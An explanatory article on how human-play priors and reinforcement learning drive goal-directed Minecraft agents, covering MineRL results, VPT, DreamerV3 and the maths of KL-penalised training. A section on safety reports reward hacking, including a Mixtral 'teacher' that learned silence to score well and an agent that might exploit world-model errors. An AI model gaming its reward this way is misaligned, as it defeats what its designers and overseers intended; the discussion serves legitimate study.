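# What Minecraft Agents Show about Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning as Sources of Goal-Directed Behavior

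## The diamond task and the comparison it allows

Minecraft is a video game in which a player moves through a randomly generated world of blocks, digs them up, and crafts tools and buildings from them. AI researchers have used it for years to test agents (programs that act in the game), often by having them start with nothing and obtain a diamond, or even craft a diamond pickaxe. This takes a good human player many minutes and thousands of actions, few of which bring a visible gain on their own. An agent that succeeds has sustained behavior that at least looks like the pursuit of a goal.

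People have built such agents in different ways. In reinforcement learning from scratch, the agent starts by acting at random and learns only from a score. Other agents first learn to imitate human players and then train on a score. A more recent group relies on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which write programs for the game character or pass instructions to a separate system that moves it. Since all these agents face roughly the same task, one can compare them and ask how much of their persistence comes from human behavior they learned beforehand and how much from reward.

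### From a log to a diamond pickaxe

The task takes place in survival mode, where a player begins with an empty inventory and must gather or craft everything while avoiding starvation, lava and monsters. The order of the steps is largely fixed because the player needs certain tools to collect the materials for better ones. The last column below gives the points an agent earned the first time it got each item in the MineRL competitions, held yearly from 2019 to 2021. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) lists these points.

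| Item | How a player gets it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree until a block of wood breaks off | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 |
| Sticks | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Craft from stone at the table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from stone and sticks at the table | 32 |
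| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace, with fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Craft from diamonds and sticks at the table | outside the contest |

The best source for human times on this sequence is *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI. The researchers paid experienced players to start in fresh worlds and try to craft a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. The median player had a crafting table after about 50 seconds (970 consecutive actions), wooden tools after 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) and stone tools after 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions). The median for the diamond pickaxe is unknown because fewer than half of the attempts produced one. The figure people usually quote,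 20 minutes or 24,000 actions, is therefore a lower bound. Most of the difficulty is underground for people too. Players got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes (play sessions with a fixed cut-off), diamonds in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The action counts are for the native human interface, in which the player sees the screen and sends mouse and keyboard actions 20 times per second. Crafting means opening a menu and dragging items into the right slots with the cursor. Many research environments simplify this. In MineRL, for example, "craft a wooden pickaxe" is a single action that works whenever the player has the ingredients.

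### The vocabulary of training

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. In most of these systems, it is a neural network that takes in the observations so far, o_1, …, o_t, and gives a probability π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) for every action a_t available at moment t. Reward is a number that the designers attach to events in the game. They can reward the diamond alone or give a milestone reward for each item on the way, as in the table.

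Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy so that it collects more reward. As the agent plays, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. "From scratch" means that the network starts with random weights and training uses no human gameplay. RL depends on the agent getting some reward early on, because until then the algorithm has no rewarded actions to make more likely.

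Behavioral cloning needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to play while it learns. The network learns from recordings of people to predict, at each moment, what the person did next. Training minimizes the sum of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) over the recording, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the action the person took. The result is a behavioral prior, a distribution over actions that the agent has before anyone rewards it. Fine-tuning is further training of such a network, on narrower recordings or on reward.

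A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and often what reward it will get, if it takes a given action. Once the predictions are good enough, the policy can train on predicted sequences instead of in the game. This is called imagination training, and it saves much of the time spent running the slow game. DreamerV3, an agent of this type, got diamonds after starting from random weights.

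A language-model agent starts from a network that has learned to continue text, including a lot of text about Minecraft. It usually reads a description of the game and, instead of pressing keys, writes either a program that carries out whole actions or the next subgoal for a separate, learned controller. The first approach is called a code interface, and many projects use a library called Mineflayer for it.

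### Why random play gets no wood

A small calculation by Baker and colleagues explains most of the difficulty of training from scratch. To get one log with the native interface, an agent already facing a tree must attack on 60 consecutive steps. If a random policy attacks with probability one half at each step, it succeeds with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. At 20 actions per second, a player pressing at random would wait more than three billion years, on average, for such a run. A log is the first and easiest item, and every later reward depends on getting it, so milestone rewards do not help an agent that cannot reach the first milestone.

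The chance of getting a log depends heavily on how likely the policy is to attack at each step. A policy that attacks 95% of the time when it faces a tree gets its log in about one attempt out of 20 (0.95^60 is roughly 0.05), which is often enough for RL to learn from. The basic argument for a behavioral prior is that it only has to make the next rewarded event likely enough to happen during training, not contain the whole task.

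The tool also affects how often random play finds wood. In a practice task called Treechop, the MineRL organizers put the agent in a forest with an iron axe, which cuts a log in about half a second instead of three. A random agent then needs about ten attacks in a row, which is rare but does happen. Guss and colleagues report that a random policy collected 3.8 logs per episode in its best stretch. A standard RL algorithm did no better (3.7), while behavioral cloning on human recordings collected 43.9. People reached the maximum of 64 every time. Short RL training can therefore fail to improve on random play even when random play finds some reward.

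### The MineRL competitions

The MineRL contests tested this at scale and were the first to try the different approaches on the same diamond task. An agent had 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes, from a random starting point in a new world. It saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and its inventory, and its score was the sum of the points in the table, averaged over many episodes. A run that ends at the iron pickaxe earns 547 points, and a complete run earns 1,571. The organizers supplied over 60 million recorded pairs of game state and human action, collected from players who agreed to recording on a public server.

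*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first contest, which limited each entry to 8 million steps in the game, about 110 hours of play, to encourage learning with little practice. In the final round, the organizers retrained each entry from random weights using the entrant's code, with altered actions and with textures that no entrant had seen. No agent got a diamond. The winning agent scored 61.61 and reached the second-to-last prerequisite. It was trained with RL and the human recordings, and it used a hierarchy in which one policy chooses among sub-policies.

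The results below the winner are more useful for the question of priors. The second-place team learned entirely from the recordings, without taking any steps in the game, and scored 42.41. The third-place team cloned human actions, then refined the result with RL, and scored 40.80. An agent trained by RL with no human data came ninth, with 7.87. At this budget, human recordings helped a great deal, and it is far from clear that RL on top of them added anything. But these were different teams with different networks, and the gap between second and third is too small to tell us much.

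Entrants had been tailoring the actions to Minecraft by hand, so for 2020 the organizers encoded everything except the image as vectors of numbers with no readable meaning. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores of four ready-made baselines under these conditions. The two that used human demonstrations scored 2.94 and 2.39, and the two that did not scored 0.42 and 0.11. The best entry in a separate track that allowed only imitation scored 13.29. The original winner of the competition scored 72.51 but later lost its place for breaking the rules, which left 39.55 as the best valid score. As before, no entry obtained a diamond.

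The third contest kept the strict track and added an open one, in which entrants could program behavior by hand and train for as long as they liked. Entrants finally found diamonds in the open track. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the open winner, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 and got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The best score in the strict track was 76.97. WinOrGoHome used RL with 20 hand-picked actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, designed a more elaborate reward, and trained on about 2.5 billion frames, some 300 times the strict allowance. The runner-up wrote most of the behavior as fixed rules and used learning only for chopping trees; it found a diamond in 10% of runs. According to Baker and colleagues, a few earlier research agents that also used simplified actions had found diamonds in about 0.1% of episodes.

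The first reason Kanervisto and colleagues give for why it took three years is that some necessary actions are rare. An agent needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, after placing a table and looking at it, so even an immediate reward gives the algorithm few examples to learn from. A programmer can write that step as one if-then rule, whereas finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program and easier to learn. The limit of 8 million steps also allowed only about 450 full episodes, and the game ran at no more than 300 steps per second, which made everything slow to tune.

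### What kind of comparison this is

WinOrGoHome also entered the strict track, with an agent that learned by imitation alone, and came second with a score of 22.97. The team scored 28 times higher with RL, but the amount of practice, the actions and the reward changed along with the method, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better RL is. The wider literature on Minecraft agents has the same problem, on a larger scale and with no common rules.

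Social scientists use the term "natural experiment" for some comparisons in which the investigator did not assign the treatments. In 1996, Copenhagen gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administration, and a researcher later used the split to study turnout in a referendum. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, shows that scholars apply the term to anything from a lottery that somebody else ran to any non-randomized comparison between a treated group and an untreated one. She reserves it for cases where an external factor decides who gets the treatment, in a way that the researcher neither designed nor knows, and gives every unit some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Minecraft research does not meet that standard. It is a natural experiment only in the loosest sense, with training methods as the treatments and agents as the units, because each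 team chose its own method.

A comparison between agents is informative to the extent that the choice of training method was unrelated to how well each agent would have done anyway. Chance alone doesn't guarantee this. In Titiunik's example, a fan blows some applications off a desk, but if the pile is in alphabetical order, the fan takes mostly the top of the alphabet, and surnames are correlated with ethnicity and much else. With Minecraft agents the link is clearer. Baker and colleagues chose the mouse and keyboard partly so that their agent's actions would match those of the people in their videos, and they report that this choice makes most simple tasks nearly impossible for RL from scratch. Teams without human video had good reason to pick an easier interface. The training method is therefore correlated with the difficulty of the game, and a table of success rates doesn't separate their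 effects.

Even so, one agent that finds diamonds without human data is enough to refute the claim that such data are necessary, however unusual its set-up. It doesn't show how much human data help. Better evidence on that question comes from single projects in which one team trains two agents that differ in only one ingredient. These comparisons are ordinary experiments, because the team decides which agent gets the ingredient.

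### Three tests of sustained pursuit

A diamond count is also a crude measure of goal-directed behavior, since an agent could in principle collect diamonds by a fixed routine. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes reward devaluation, a standard method psychologists use to separate goals from habits in animals. A rat learns where the water is in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, this counts as evidence that a goal guided it. Few Minecraft studies have run such a clean test, but one can check whether an agent completes a chain of dependent steps, recovers from setbacks, and changes its method when the usual one is blocked.

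In an invented session, an agent chops wood, makes a table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone, and makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It mines iron ore but has no coal to smelt it with, so it burns spare planks instead. A skeleton kills the agent on its way back through a cave, and it reappears on the surface with nothing. It walks to the nearest tree and starts again. The steps up to the iron ore are the chain, burning the planks is a change of means, and going back to the trees is recovery. An agent that couldn't change means would keep opening and closing the menu of the unlit furnace. One that couldn't recover might return to the cave and hit iron ore with its bare hands, as if it still had the pickaxe.

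A study can show whether an agent recovers from death only if the episode continues afterward. In the MineRL contests, death ended the episode. In Baker and colleagues' environment, the character drops everything when it dies and reappears near its starting point in the same world, and the network keeps its memory of what came before.

Passing also doesn't settle where the behavior came from. A network that has cloned enough human play may produce the chain because people who hold a log tend to make planks next, and it may head for the trees after a death because people with empty inventories do that too. Players commonly burn planks as fuel, so the network may have copied that as well. A change of means is stronger evidence when people in the recordings rarely met the obstacle.

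## What theory predicts about a prior and a reward

Theory gives a fairly exact account of how a behavioral prior and a reward combine, and one can hold its predictions against the Minecraft results. Suppose a designer has a policy π0, for example one cloned from human play, and wants a policy π that earns more reward without drifting far from π0. The standard objective is the average reward minus a charge for drifting, called a KL penalty:

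J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π0)

Here x is a stretch of behavior, such as one attempt to chop down a tree, and r(x) is its reward. E_π is the average over behavior that π produces. KL(π‖π0), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over the same behavior. It is zero when the policies match and large when π often produces behavior that π0 rarely produces. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and β is the reward subtracted for each nat.

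### The best policy under the penalty

The quickest way to find the best π is to write down the answer and check it. Let

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all behaviors, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J makes the π0 terms cancel and leaves

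J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique best policy.

The odds between any two behaviors after training are therefore their prior odds times exp(reward difference/β). *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), points out that the prior odds stay the same if the rewards are equal. Human style can therefore persist wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between styles. Suppose an imitator looks for diamonds in caves three times as often as it digs tunnels, and both methods earn the same reward. After training, it should find far more diamonds but still prefer caves by three to one.

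*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of an agent's states, which is closer to a Minecraft episode. An agent can change only its own actions, not where the game puts the diamonds, so when the game involves chance, the formula holds at each step rather than for whole sequences. The best policy multiplies the prior probability of each action by exp(Q/β) and normalizes, where Q is the reward the agent can expect after that action minus the penalties it will still incur.

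### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Their derivation sets β to 1 and keeps all rewards at or below zero, so exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that x succeeds. Using Bayes' rule to find the probability of each behavior given success then produces the same formula. In their example, r is the log probability that a sentence is inoffensive, and the trained model's distribution over sentences is the original model's distribution conditioned on the sentence being inoffensive.

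The Minecraft counterpart is an agent that plays the way the cloned player does in episodes where it happens to get a diamond. In principle, one could produce the same behavior without further training by running the cloned player repeatedly and discarding the failed episodes. The penalty coefficient β sets how much the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as near-certain truth, while a strong one gives a modest update.

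Korbak and colleagues argue that RL fine-tuning succeeds in language models because of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, not because of reward maximization. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-reward text. This worry seems weaker in Minecraft, where getting diamonds the same way every time is acceptable. Baker and colleagues used their penalty for a more practical reason, which is that RL can erase cloned skills before they lead to reward. Their run without the penalty stalled at the early items.

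The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to completion, and real training often doesn't. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian picture doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern other researchers found. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping early at the same divergence. A policy fine-tuned with no penalty still starts from the prior, so it can keep much of the prior's behavior even though the objective doesn't refer to the prior.

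### Two rare behaviors

If β is 0.1 and one rare behavior earns a reward 1 higher than everything else, its odds rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,026. A behavior with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 then has odds of about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. The random policy from the earlier calculation gets a log with probability 2^−60, and the same reward raises this to about 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion.

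The size of the penalty explains the difference. Always doing a behavior of prior probability p incurs a penalty of log(1/p) nats. For 1 in 10,000 that is 9.2 nats, or 0.92 in reward, which a gain of 1 just outweighs. For 2^−60 it is 41.6 nats, or 4.2 in reward. A reward of 4.2 would give the random policy even odds of getting a log, but no reward can raise a probability of exactly zero.

An agent that learns from scratch also has a prior, which is to press buttons uniformly at random. Such training often includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the actions varied. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the bonus is a KL penalty with the uniform policy as π0. Baker and colleagues replaced it with a KL penalty for diverging from the cloned policy, because they reasoned that an agent that doesn't yet know which actions lead to reward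 should act like a person rather than at random.

All this assumes that the training algorithm can compare every possible behavior, but it learns only from what the agent tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, which is 10,000 tries for the first behavior and about 10^18 for a log from random play. The RL runs of Baker and colleagues covered roughly 14 billion frames. Even if every frame had started a new attempt at a tree, the expected number of logs from random play would be about one hundred-millionth. A bigger reward or a smaller β would change the optimum but make no practical difference, because an agent playing randomly would almost certainly never get a log to learn from.

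The same arithmetic shows why designers reward milestones. If a chain has ten steps and the agent gets each one right one time in ten, it completes the chain on average once in ten billion tries. If designers reward every step, the agent needs only about ten tries to first succeed at a step, and RL can make that step reliable before the agent has to manage the next.

### When the penalty runs the other way

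KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two best-known Minecraft agents with a human prior use it in opposite directions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent whose penalty is KL(π‖π0), as in the derivation. The penalty in the appendix of Baker and colleagues puts the pretrained policy first, which by the usual convention means KL(π0‖π), the average of log(π0(x)/π(x)) over what the prior does. This penalizes the policy for dropping things the prior does, but hardly at all for adding things it doesn't do.

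The numbers from the example are very different in this direction. Suppose the policy gives probability q to a behavior that is very unlikely under the prior. Everything else then has a total probability of 1 − q, and the penalty is −0.1 · log(1 − q). The net gain, q + 0.1 · log(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.9, no matter how rare the behavior was under the prior.

| Prior probability of the rewarded behavior | Average tries before the first success | Best policy with KL(π‖π0) | Best policy with KL(π0‖π) |
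|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 69% | 90% |
| 2^−60 | about 10^18 | about 2 × 10^−14 | 90% |

So with KL(π0‖π), a behavior's rarity under the prior holds the agent back only because the agent seldom samples it. The penalty mainly preserves some of the old repertoire, here a tenth of it, which is useful when some skills have not yet earned reward. The calculation covers a single choice, but Baker and colleagues applied their penalty at every step. They started its coefficient at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, so the penalty weakened and the policy could eventually maximize reward however unlike the prior it became. They report that a high coefficient kept the agent from optimizing the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills.

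Hafner and colleagues reversed the direction of the KL divergence used in an existing algorithm to hold the policy to "the space of reasonable behaviors". Their algorithm uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so exp(r/β) is an idealization in their case.

### Does the penalty keep behavior human-like?

Designers also use KL penalties for safety, reasoning that if people never do something terrible, a policy that stays close to a model of people shouldn't either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can fail because the model only approximates how people behave.

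Part of their argument needs no unusual assumptions. Behavioral cloning makes KL(people‖π0) small, which ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do, but not that it gives almost none to what people never do. If it gives one chance in a thousand to an action no person would take, a policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty and sometimes takes that action. Reward can then amplify it. With KL(π‖π0) and the numbers above, the action's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 96%. The penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also notes.

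Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human actions and initially gives shorter programs more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out. Suppose something unprecedented happens. For every program that fits the human record, there is a modified version that behaves identically until this event and maximizes reward afterward. Both versions fit the record equally well, so the modified one has less weight only because its code is longer. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the modified version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

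Those Δ bits describe the reward, the event, a target value and a fixed search routine. When all four are simple, a policy can switch to near-maximal reward for a one-time penalty of roughly 0.69 × Δ nats, however long it continues afterward. More human data hardly helps, because the data affects the bound only through the complexity of events that have not yet happened, which grows extremely slowly. The result is alarming if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume because real reward functions are imperfect.

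Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral, a language model, which played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. With 10 nats, it sometimes did the same. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student with repeated silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify simple, unhuman behavior from an imitator. As they acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence would be simple whether or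 not it earned the most reward.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that an agent able to extrapolate reward to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behavior to it as well. The reply was that reward generalizes further, since one can recognize a won chess game without recognizing the moves as one's own. That seems right to me for chess, but the theorem has a weaker point, which is that it proves only that a high-reward policy with a low KL penalty exists. If Δ is 100, an agent sampling from the imitator would need about 10^30 tries to find it. A capable planner might find it anyway, and so might RL if partial versions of the policy also earned reward.

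A stronger penalty is not an easy fix. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), raising the penalty's weight suppressed reward hacking in a language model, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the person. The leftover probability is its chance of asking for help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at scale. The caution can also go in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with a deliberately pessimistic reward model, training did better without a KL penalty.

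Minecraft agents meet few of the theorem's assumptions. Their imitators are ordinary neural networks trained on a limited set of videos, and in Baker and colleagues' case the penalty runs in the other direction and fades away. Near-maximal reward is also roughly what the researchers want, since the game itself registers each item and the agent cannot tamper with the count. Dreamer 4 comes closer to the theorem, because its penalty runs in the right direction and it learns from a predicted reward in a predicted world, where the agent could gain reward by exploiting prediction errors. Its penalty applies at each step, and 0.001 nats per step comes to 24 nats over 24,000 actions, more than the larger budget in the Mixtral test. A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, suspects that in language models the penalty keeps sentences natural but does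 little to constrain long-term plans. If the same holds in Minecraft, an agent could move like a person while pursuing the reward in a way no person would.

### Predictions for the Minecraft agents

If this account is right, the prior determines which behaviors an agent can learn. Two agents with the same reward and different priors should stall at different items. Each should stall at the first step that its prior makes too rare to sample, even if it already has the ingredients. Improving the prior at that step should let the agent progress, but raising the reward for the step should not.

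Reward determines which of the reachable behaviors the agent selects. A cloned agent with no reward should do a little of everything players do. Training on reward should make the rewarded items more common, with the largest proportional gains for items late in the sequence. In the example, a behavior with a prior probability of one half can at most double in frequency, while the 1-in-10,000 behavior becomes almost 7,000 times as frequent.

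Reward can also work without a human prior, but someone has to make exploration easier. If each choice of action lasts ten steps, 60 consecutive attacks become six decisions, and the chance of a log from random play rises from 2^−60 to 1 in 64. Faster mining and one-action crafting help in the same way. An agent that started from random button presses and reliably collected logs through the native interface without such help would be strong evidence against this account.

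## Learning from a random start: DreamerV3 and its predecessors

DreamerV3 is the best-known agent to find diamonds in Minecraft starting from random weights. Danijar Hafner and three colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto designed it as a general learner for over 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and then ran it on Minecraft. It doesn't refute the account above, because its version of the game makes the first steps much easier than the native human interface does. But it does show how much an agent can learn from reward without ever seeing a person play. This section starts with an OpenAI project from two years earlier, because it varied the rewards while keeping the agent and the game the same.

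### Rewarding items other than the target

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch any of 107 items on command, from dirt to diamond tools, without using recordings of human play. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image, its inventory and a code for the target item. It had five minutes to get the item and earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded. It kept receiving new targets in the same world until it died, failed twice in a row or reached 30 minutes.

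The environment helped the agent in several ways. Crafting was a single action, each movement lasted four game steps, and a special attack action kept hitting a block for a number of steps that depended on the tool in hand. Each new episode also had a 50% chance of starting with the inventory from the end of the last one. Kanitscheider and colleagues compared four training setups and counted an item as learned if the agent got it in at least 5% of attempts.

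| Training setup | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reward only for the target item | 17 |
| Also a fixed bonus for any item on the list | 43 |
| Bonus only for items the agent can't yet get reliably | about 70 |
| Also a curriculum that chooses the targets | 82 |

The first agent stopped progressing early, at items a player can pick up on the surface or make from wood. It got no reward for mining coal when its target was a ladder. The second agent got a small bonus for items other than its target, and it learned to mine underground, craft stone tools and even make an iron shovel. But the bonus could also distract the agent, because gathering easy items sometimes brought more reward than trying for a hard target. In the third setup, the bonus for an item ended once the agent's success rate on it passed 10%, which let the researchers make the bonus ten times as large.

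The curriculum in the fourth setup chose targets by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each item. About 90% of practice went to the roughly 20% of items whose rates were changing most, up or down. Counting only improvements gave nearly as many items, 79, but the agent kept forgetting how to work underground while it practiced on the surface.

The increase from 17 to 43 items comes from a fairly clean test of rewarding intermediate items, and it fits the prediction that an agent stalls at the first step it rarely samples. The evidence is thin, though, because Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run per setup, each of which took 21 days on 32 GPUs. They describe the project as "partial work", although they found little variation between runs. Their best agent learned to get a few diamond items, but this was easier than finding a diamond from an empty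 inventory because the agent could inherit an iron pickaxe from an earlier episode.

### DreamerV3's world model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes three networks that train at the same time: a world model that predicts what will happen, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that serves as the policy.

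The world model is a recurrent state-space model. It doesn't predict the next image directly but works with a memory h_t and a compact code z_t for the current moment:

- Memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Code after seeing the observation x_t: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- Guess at the code before seeing it: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

Suppose the agent is hitting a tree. The memory records that it has been attacking the same block for a while, so the guess should include a broken block and a log in the inventory. The encoder q receives the actual screen and inventory, so its code represents what really happened. Other networks use h_t and z_t to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

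Training minimizes a sum of three losses, L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep. The prediction loss L_pred penalizes poor reconstructions and poor predictions of the reward and the end of the episode. The other two measure the gap between the code and the guess:

- Dynamics loss: L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
- Representation loss: L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The KL divergence here compares two predictions about the state of the game, not two policies as in the KL penalty. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats whatever is inside it as a constant. The dynamics loss therefore improves the guesses, and the representation loss makes the codes easier to guess. The representation loss has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight because, if it were too strong, the encoder could give every situation the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The max(1, …) makes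 both losses constant once the KL divergence falls below 1 nat, so training then concentrates on the prediction loss.

### The critic and the actor

The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences, each of which starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of play.

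The actor's objective is the discounted return, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, with a discount factor γ of 0.997. Sixteen steps are far too few to add up such a sum, so the critic's estimate v stands in for everything after the last imagined step. Working backward from there, the return at each step is

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}]

where c_t is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. With λ at 0.95, the formula relies mostly on the imagined rewards and a little on the critic's estimate at each step. The critic then trains to predict R_t. In this way, value spreads backward. Once the critic has learned that a state with planks is worth something, a state with logs becomes valuable too, even if the planks are more than 16 steps away.

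The actor raises the probability of actions whose return beats the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that fall short. It also gets an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. Rewards differ so much between tasks that, without scaling, this bonus would hardly matter when rewards are large and would swamp them when they are tiny. Hafner and colleagues therefore divide the difference between return and estimate by max(1, S), where S is the smoothed range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. The minimum of 1 is for games like Minecraft, where an untrained agent's returns are all close to zero. Dividing by a very small S would magnify random errors in the estimates, and the actor would settle on arbitrary actions before finding any reward.

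During play, the actor chooses each action based on the current memory and code, without simulating several futures and comparing them to find the best plan. Any persistence that DreamerV3 shows therefore comes from its trained policy and memory.

### What a discount of 0.997 implies

With a discount γ of 0.997, a reward of 1 that lies n steps ahead is worth 0.997^n now. The usual rule of thumb for the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gives 333 steps, which is only about 17 seconds at 20 steps per second.

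Its effect on behavior depends on how this value compares with the entropy bonus. An entropy bonus works like a KL penalty with a uniform prior, so the best policy weights each action by exp(Q/β). Here β is 0.0003, as long as returns span no more than 1. Wasting one step delays the reward and reduces its remaining value by 0.3%. The last column of the table gives the resulting odds that an ideal actor with a perfect critic chooses a useful action over one that wastes a step.

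| Steps until a reward of 1 | Game time | Value now | Odds of the useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.74 | about 1,600 to 1 |
| 333 | 17 seconds | 0.37 | about 40 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 0.05 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 24,000 | 20 minutes | 5 × 10^−32 | 1 to 1 |

If the only reward were for a diamond 20 minutes away, this actor would get practically no signal favoring chopping wood over jumping on the spot, even if the critic's value estimates were accurate. A discount closer to 1 would help, since at 0.9999 a reward 24,000 steps ahead keeps about 9% of its value. But the critic would still have nothing to learn from until the agent found a diamond, which doesn't happen in random play.

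DreamerV3 earns 1 point for each of 12 milestone items from log to diamond, so it only needs to look ahead to the next item. Four early items (planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe) each take one crafting action in this environment, so an agent with enough wood can collect four points within seconds.

However, each item earns a reward only once per episode. The table, sticks and wooden pickaxe take nine planks, which come from three logs, but the second and third logs earn nothing. A furnace takes eight pieces of stone and an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but only the first piece of stone and the first ingot earn a reward. To get further, the agent has to collect unrewarded items that it can use later. The critic makes this possible by giving a higher value to states with more wood. An agent that collects these items has learned to treat one thing as a means to another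 without imitating anyone.

The late gaps are much longer than the early ones. A player with an iron pickaxe may search underground for many minutes before finding a diamond, and the last point has almost no effect on the policy when it is that far in the future. Kanitscheider and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 on steps that mostly lasted a fifth of a second, which gives a horizon of about 200 seconds, 12 times as long as DreamerV3's.

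### The Minecraft experiment

Hafner and colleagues built their environment on MineRL. At each step, the agent chose one of 25 actions, which covered moving, turning the camera, attacking, and crafting or equipping items without opening a menu. It saw a 64-by-64-pixel image, the number of each item in its inventory, and its health, hunger and breath. It also saw the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, so it could tell which milestones it had already reached. In addition to the milestone points, it earned 0.01 for each heart of health it regained and was penalized 0.01 for each heart it lost. Episodes ended after 36,000 steps (30 minutes) or when the character died.

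They also made blocks break within a few steps, because random play at normal speed almost never holds the attack button for long enough. They put the chance of breaking a block of wood at about 10^−560, assuming 25 possible actions and 400 steps. With the 60 steps used in the earlier calculation, the chance would be about 10^−84, which is just as hopeless. If a block takes three steps, the chance is one in 15,625, which is rare but well within reach of a long training run.

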